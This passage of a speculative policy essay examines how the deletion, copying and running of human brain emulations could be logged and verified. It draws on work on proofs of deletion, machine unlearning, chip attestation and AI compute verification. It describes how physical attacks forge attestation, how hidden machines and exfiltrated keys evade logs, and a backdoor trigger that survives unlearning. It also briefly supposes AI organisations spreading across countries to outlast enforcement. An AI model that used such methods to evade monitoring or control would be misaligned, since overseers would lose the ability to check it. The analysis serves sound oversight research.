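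Newer schemes suit an emulation better. In Kalai and Raizes's scheme, the server needs a quantum computer, but the user needs only an ordinary one. The user can check, without damaging the stored data, whether the server has leaked it to someone else. The user can also retrieve the data and confirm in the same step that the server no longer has it. An emulation's representative could use this to move a paused person from one host to another without leaving a copy behind.

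*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes a scheme in which a quantum server computes on encrypted data and then proves that it has deleted the data. In principle, a host could run an emulation this way without being able to read it. The host would need a quantum computer large enough to emulate a whole brain, and computing on encrypted data would slow the emulation down.

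### What machine unlearning can prove

AI companies face a similar problem when someone asks them to remove personal data from a trained model. Retraining the model without the data is expensive, so researchers developed shortcuts, known as machine unlearning. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove that no test of a model's outputs can show that a shortcut worked. For any model that seems to have had the data removed, they can build another with identical outputs that still contains everything the original model learned. They add the original model's internal features to a hidden layer and connect them to the output with weights of zero.

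A model can appear to have forgotten something that a little more training restores. In one experiment, researchers trained image classifiers on data in which 1 per cent of the images carried a hidden trigger that made the model give a chosen wrong answer. With one kind of trigger, the attack worked 95 per cent of the time. Editing the model's last layer cut this to 1.5 per cent, but a single further training step, using 120 clean images and eight with the trigger, raised it to 97 per cent. A model that had never seen the trigger stayed at 1 to 2 per cent after the same step.

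If a host claimed to have erased one memory from an emulation, asking the emulation about that memory would prove little. The emulation might be unable to recall the event even though the memory was still in its state and a small adjustment could bring it back. Inspecting the state would give better evidence, but only about that copy of the state.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that evidence that a model has forgotten someone's data must come from how the model was computed. For simpler models fitted with exact formulas, they can subtract a person's data and get the same model that retraining would give, which worked in all 2,400 of their tests. Attested software could provide similar evidence about an edit to an emulation by showing which program changed its state.

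*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove, without a trusted chip, that a model was changed by an agreed procedure. A company asks a phone to remove certain data from the phone's own version of an AI model. The phone publishes a commitment to the model before and after the change, which fixes each version without revealing it. It then produces a mathematical proof that the agreed procedure turns the first version into the second. Generating the proof takes about two hours for an image model.

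Maheri and colleagues say they don't try to prove that the phone has deleted the old model, since a copy may remain in storage. Instead, they offer "verifiable use", in which every later answer must come with evidence that the new model produced it. An emulation's log could have a similar rule that no approved machine may run a state marked as deleted. This would stop the host from selling the old emulation's work to customers who asked for such evidence, but the host could still run the emulation in secret.

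### One deletion from beginning to end

The strongest practical evidence of deletion combines key destruction with a complete history. Suppose a laboratory scans a brain in 2050 with an attested scanner that immediately encrypts the data, using a key made inside a chip. The emulation runs for ten years, only in enclaves, and every transfer of the key is logged. Five trustees hold shares of a spare key. In 2060, the emulation asks for deletion and its representative agrees.

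1. The enclave stops the emulation and logs the final step number, the authority for the deletion and the words "deletion started".
2. The software reads the log to find every instance, every saved state and every chip that has held a key.
3. Each of those chips erases its keys and any readable data, then signs a statement that it has done so.
4. The trustees erase their shares. At least three have to succeed.
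5. When all the statements have arrived, the software adds "deletion completed" and the witnesses sign the new checkpoint.

Each deletion has two log entries because the power might fail halfway through. With only one, written before the keys were erased, a power cut could leave a record of a deletion that never happened.

For the final entry to be true, all of the following have to hold.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
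|---|---|
| The scan left nothing readable outside the encryption | A technician kept raw images, or brain slices good enough to scan again |
| Every key was unpredictable | The chip picked its random numbers from a list known to its maker |
| The approved software never released the state or a key | A bug or an overlooked administrator login exposed the memory |
| Every chip that held a key kept it secret until it was erased | Someone with physical access extracted it |
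| Only genuine chips received keys | A thief used the manufacturer's signing key to certify a fake |
| The log listed every chip, instance and saved state | The software missed one, or too many witnesses were dishonest |
| Every chip really erased its keys and readable data | A chip reported success although the data remained |
| No more than two shares of the spare key survived | Three trustees kept theirs |
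| Nobody ever breaks the cipher while encrypted copies exist | A new mathematical method or a better computer defeats it |
| No instance is still running on encrypted data | A host had started one that needed no key to continue |
| An unreadable state counts as deleted | The law, or the emulation, required the destruction of the data itself |

The last row is a matter of definition, but each of the other ten could be false without leaving any sign in the log. If a verifier gave each of those ten a 99 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that all ten were true. They are not independent, because one flaw in a popular chip could make several false at once.

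The host can improve some of these odds with little effort. It can overwrite every encrypted copy it knows about, so that fewer remain for someone to decrypt later. It can also use chips from several manufacturers, so that no single manufacturer's mistake exposes every key. However, an emulation that moves between chips is only as safe as the weakest one it has run on.

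## Broken chips, hidden machines and rules that rely on the record

Every signed entry in an emulation's log depends on a chip keeping its signing key secret from whoever physically holds the chip. A bank that rents protected machines from a cloud company can usually rely on this, because the company gains little from attacking its own hardware and would lose customers if anyone found out. But an emulation's log is supposed to provide evidence about the company that owns the servers, which can open them whenever it likes with no verifier present.

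### What physical access makes possible

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that AMD and Intel both exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats their protected virtual machines are designed to resist, so customers must trust the place where the machine is kept. In September and October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret signing keys from leading server processors. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000. With a stolen key, an attacker can forge attestation reports that pass the standard checks.

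Intel (2025) responded that its memory encryption does not cover these attacks, and that anyone relying on a machine should understand how well it is physically protected. No software update can fully solve the problem. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) explains that a real repair would require changing the processor's encryption hardware, and considers it unrealistic to wait for such a repair.

A host that broke into one machine this way could read the emulation's state and run copies on ordinary computers that keep no log. It could also use the stolen signing key to report a speed ratio of 1 when the true ratio was 20, or to certify that a chip had erased a key it still held. Honest witnesses would countersign these entries without noticing anything wrong.

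### Proving where a machine is

Most responses to the 2025 attacks try to establish where a machine is. A processor in a guarded data centre produces the same kind of attestation report as one on an attacker's workbench. Rezabek and colleagues therefore combine the processor's report with one from a separate security chip in the same computer. The cloud company issues a certificate for that chip. Their protocol links the two reports, so an attacker can't pair a report from a machine at home with a certificate from a machine in the data centre.

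Instead of the second chip, Sakurai's system uses the unique identity number that appears in each processor's attestation evidence. The organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate for that number, and the verifier checks that the number in the certificate matches the one in the evidence. This added about 5 milliseconds to the check on Intel's TDX. The system also covers AMD and Arm designs, and the organisation can cancel a certificate as soon as it sells a machine or discovers a break-in. According to Flashbots, a blockchain company, Google Cloud now has a simpler system, a public registry where anyone can look up whether a processor belongs to Google.

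These methods all move trust from the chip to whoever guards it. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, arguing that attacking its own machines would harm its reputation more than it could gain. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines, including through bad management or tampering by suppliers. But if an emulation's host signs the certificate itself, the certificate proves that the machine belongs to the host, which can therefore attack it.

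Location would be better evidence if someone independent had custody of the machines. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" in which the inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the inspected party controls what leaves the room to protect its secrets. A regulator or charitable trust could own the building where an emulation runs, and the company selling the emulation's work would be a tenant with no access to the machines. Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes, already keep a shared register of chips and their locations. They can visit a machine to confirm where it is, and they add machines to the register by majority vote.

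The custodian could then carry out the attack itself. It would have less to gain from a stolen worker than the worker's employer would, but a government might force it to act. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an employee of Ritual, another blockchain company, points out that the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These are demands for records, and the recipient may not tell its customers about them. The writer also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they ship, and that a government could order them to hand over the keys.

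Spreading the work among more operators would help catch false results but not prevent leaks. The same writer notes that if ten operators run a program, one honest operator can expose a false result, but any of the ten can leak a secret they all hold. A log can safely have many witnesses because they never see the emulation's data. The emulation should be in as few buildings as possible, and running it in ten to compare the results would create ten instances.

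### Chips made by a rival

Guards can't protect a machine whose chips left the factory with a hidden weakness. Ansari divides attackers into commercial firms, well-funded groups and states. States have the laboratories to open individual chips and read or alter them, but Ansari argues that even a state is unlikely to manage this for thousands of chips. A flaw that a state inserts during design or manufacture is a more serious danger, because it would affect the whole production run. Ansari concludes that chips used to verify agreements don't have to withstand every attack, as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

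For emulations, this standard is too low. A host stealing a person might have to break only one chip, if that chip held the key to the whole state, whereas a country hiding a large AI training run would have to break thousands. An inspector who found the damage a month later could not get the copy back. A designer could restore some of Ansari's protection by giving each of the 5,500 or more chips a separate key to its own share of the state, and releasing the keys only to an equal number of different chip identities. This would not help against a flaw present in every chip.

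Rival states would also disagree about whose factories to trust. Baker and colleagues count untrusted designers and manufacturers among the main obstacles to verification between the United States and China. They also cite Intel's report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protections in 2024. Some flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

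Their alternative is to watch the main chips with separate devices, which can be simple and have published designs. Both sides could take apart a random sample to check that the devices match those designs. Christiano's signing device is simple enough to suit this approach well.

Someone still has to design the device, and Bostrom and Shulman discuss who should do this for "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between powers that distrust each other. If the two sides build one together, the more skilled side may hide a flaw that the other can't find, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side design it and the more skilled side inspect it. This fails if the less skilled side can't design anything good enough, but a device that counts and signs is much easier to design than a machine with human-level intelligence.

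If every log entry needed signatures from two devices, one made by each rival, a forger would have to defeat both. The emulation's memories can't be protected this way, because the processor that computes the next state has to read the current one. A flaw in that processor is enough to expose them.

### Machines outside the scheme

A host that already has a readable copy of an emulation can run it on unlogged machines without tampering with the logged ones.

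Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking a country's declared computer use and ruling out undeclared use. Undeclared work could run on known or hidden machines. In known data centres, they would have inspectors account for all the chips' time, using workload certificates, power meters or taps on the cables between chips. To detect hidden machines, inspectors would track chips from the factory to their destruction, so they would notice a missing batch even if nobody had found the building that housed it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips.

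Baker and colleagues rate a scheme by its weakest part because a country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If hidden machines are the easiest way to abuse an emulation, better logging on known machines will do little to stop a determined host.

Baker and colleagues chose their threshold of thousands of chips for several months partly because checking smaller jobs would intrude on small companies and even home computers. Methods based on samples and estimates might also fail to distinguish a small violation from random error. For example, using 5,000 chips for three months takes 10.8 million chip-hours. If 5,500 chips could run a one-petabyte emulation at ordinary speed, a secret 48-hour interrogation would use 264,000 chip-hours, about 2.4 per cent of that total. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, records that accounted for 94 per cent of the computing time would leave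 enough unexplained to run such an emulation continuously.

A slow emulation might not need any AI chips. Suppose an ordinary server has 4 terabytes of memory and can read it at 500 gigabytes a second. Then 250 servers could hold one petabyte, and each would take eight seconds to read its share. If every one-millisecond step required reading the whole state, the emulation would run 8,000 times slower than a living brain, and one subjective hour would take about 11 months. Software that read only the active parts of the brain would be faster. A register of AI chips would not include these servers. A stored copy would be even harder to find because, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, stored data is physically much smaller than the equipment they propose to track.

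For a single emulation, it would be more useful to monitor outgoing data. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep an AI model's weights inside one data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. An emulation's size would make this easier. A connection of a million bits a second would be ample for conversation, but would take about 254 years to send out a petabyte. Even if the host compressed the state to a tenth of its size, sending it would take about 25 years.

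However, a 256-bit encryption key could leave through the same connection in less than a millisecond. A host that already had an encrypted backup outside could then decrypt it. The limit works only if all the backups are inside too, or if their keys are somewhere else. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying the disks out.

Employees can report activity that the hardware doesn't record. Baker and colleagues propose interviews, physical inspections, and rewards and protected channels for whistleblowers. They warn that a small operation needs few people, so it may have nobody willing to talk. A host could make a leak even less likely by staffing the operation with copies of one loyal emulation. Inspectors could count the computers in a building and look for hidden rooms, but they would have trouble recognising one person's file among thousands of disks.

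### What the log could do to the person in it

A complete log would show when an emulation was awake, how fast it thought, how many copies of it had lived and who had ordered each fork. Replacing its name with a random label might not hide its identity. If a company announced that it had tripled its legal staff on Tuesday morning, anyone could search the log for an emulation that split into three that morning.

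The log would also help thieves, because it has to list every stored state and every chip that has held a key. Baker and colleagues consider a similar danger, that an enemy might use a register of data centres to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This isn't very reassuring, since soldiers guarded those bases and a warhead, unlike a digital mind, couldn't be copied. A better protection is to reveal less. The IETF's draft internet standard *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* describes how a machine could prove it is inside a permitted zone without giving its coordinates.

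The owner of an emulation might use the log against it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping, so a record of unauthorised copies could help rescue the victims. But if an emulation escaped from an abusive host by copying itself to a stranger's computer, the log would show that the copy was unauthorised and came from the host's original. A court that treated emulations as property would then have enough evidence to order the copy's return.

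If an emulation can't continue without a log entry, whoever can withhold the entry can also stop the emulation. Ansari cites warnings that oppressive officials could misuse chip registers, and thinks many states would refuse to let another country disable their chips remotely. One proposal Ansari describes would require the approval of several governments. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected country's own chips issue the licences while the inspector monitors those chips' communications, so that the inspector can see each licence but can't refuse it. Similarly, an emulation's representative could issue its leases while a regulator watched.

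### Who should be able to read it

Everyone could see the event, time and speed in the sample fork entry given earlier. This makes false entries easier to spot but lets strangers learn too much about a person's life. The verifier could still do its job with narrower access.

| Reader | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Witnesses | Checkpoints, without any entries |
| The public | Each host's total instances and subjective hours, published some time later |
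| A regulator | All entries, but exact locations only during an investigation |
| The host | Entries about its own machines |
| The emulation and its representative | Every entry about that emulation, and a list of who else has read them |
| Another instance forked from it | Their shared history up to the fork, and after that only whether the other still exists |

The emulation needs to be able to read its own log without the host falsifying what it sees. The protected software could check the witnesses' signatures before showing it the entries, and the representative could read the log separately in case the host withheld the newest ones. Some emulations might prefer not to know that eighty hours of their lives had been erased, so the software should let them choose whether to see those entries.

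Letting an emulation refuse a log entirely would be riskier, because hosts could copy whichever emulations agreed to go without one. An emulation should therefore have a say in who reads its entries, but not in whether the software makes them.

### A ban on running without a log

The most direct rule would make it an offence to run an emulation without an approved log. A prosecutor who found an unlogged emulation would not have to prove that anyone had mistreated it. This would help considerably, because the host might have erased the emulation's memory of the mistreatment by rewinding it.

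A badly written ban could kill the people it was meant to protect. If an emulation had escaped to a friend's computer, the friend's easiest way to comply would be to switch it off. The law should let anyone enrol an unlogged emulation without stopping it, and penalise hosts that concealed one. The ban would also be expensive for a family wanting to look after a single relative on its own computers.

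The hardest case is a host that has its own building in a country that requires no log and sells an emulation's work over the internet. Ansari notes that domestic controls can't govern computers in other jurisdictions, so the ban would not apply to this host directly. It could affect the host's customers if the law required them to obtain log evidence with any work they bought from an emulation. Maheri and colleagues' idea of "verifiable use" would suit this purpose. The host could then sell to less careful customers or pretend that the work came from ordinary software. Bostrom and Shulman expect that organisations of minds that share a single goal could spread across several countries and survive action by any one of them.

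### A duty to preserve the state

If a host no longer wanted an emulation, the law could require it to keep the emulation's state and pass regular storage tests, since survival is easier to prove than deletion. Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose preserving copies of early AI systems so that society can later compensate those systems for restrictions it imposed for its own safety.

This rule would trap an emulation that wanted to die, because it would keep the person in storage, where some future owner could start them again. The law would need an exception for emulations that asked for deletion, and destroying the key would be the best available method. Storage would also become expensive. A host that forked an emulation a thousand times and ran each instance through a different week would have to preserve a thousand states, although it might save space by storing only the differences.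 Each state would also be another target for thieves.

A foreign host could pass the storage tests as easily as a domestic one. The difficulty is giving it a reason to take them. A family could do this by paying for storage in instalments, each due only after a successful test, but this would not stop the host from running a second copy on another machine.

### Part of the key with someone else

If an outside trustee held part of the key to an emulation's encrypted backup, the host would need the trustee's help every time it started the emulation from that backup, and the trustee would have its own record of each start. The trustee could be the emulation's representative.

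This protects stored emulations much better than running ones. The chips that run an emulation need the complete key, and the 2025 attacks showed that a machine's owner may be able to extract secrets from them. Once the owner has the complete key, the trustee's part no longer protects the emulation. The trustee could also cause a death by losing its part or refusing to provide it after a power cut. Dividing that part among several people would make accidental loss less likely, but a government could still order them to refuse.

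The trustee can stay at home when the emulation's backup goes abroad. A foreign host that steals only the encrypted file can't run it, so this rule is more effective against theft than a ban. The trustee must know which machine would receive the key. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts a chip's private key could use it to fake the chip's location, so the trustee should release its part of the decryption key only to a building with a custodian it trusts. The rule gives no protection if the foreign host scanned the person itself, because that host wouldn't need a trustee to run the emulation.

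### A presumption that a copy survives

When a host claims to have deleted an emulation, the law could presume that a copy survives unless the host shows otherwise. Nuclear inspections offer some precedent. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

A host that was ever able to read the state can't rebut the presumption, even if it is honest. Severe penalties based on it would therefore punish honest and dishonest hosts alike. They might even encourage hosts to keep copies, since deleting them would bring no benefit.

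Milder consequences would be fairer. The host might have to accept further inspections, carry insurance in case a copy appeared, and pay a large penalty if one did. It could avoid these duties by showing that it never had a chance to make a usable copy, for example because it encrypted the data during the scan, left the machines with an independent custodian and logged every use of the key. When the evidence is unclear in other cases, Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for an explanation, then moving on to focused investigations, closer inspections and finally temporary shutdowns or partial penalties.

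A presumption has little effect on a foreign host with no property in the country, but a court could apply it to whoever sent the emulation there. A company that moved an emulation to a host without a log would then be liable for any copy that later appeared, and would have a reason to choose its partners carefully.

### Reaching hosts with no domestic ties

None of these rules would protect an emulation that a host had scanned, run and sold entirely in countries without logs. Protecting it would require international cooperation. Ansari discusses the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments agree on common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. A similar group could agree on standards for logs and restrict trade in emulated work from countries that refused to adopt them. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, because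 it lets members request inspections of suspicious sites in other member countries.

Governments could also require chip makers to build in the logging hardware. A handful of companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, so a few governments could impose this requirement on most of the supply. But Ansari warns that chip production may spread to more countries before the hardware is ready. Human emulation may take longer still, and by the time it arrives, a host that wants to avoid logging may be able to buy chips from a manufacturer that doesn't include it.
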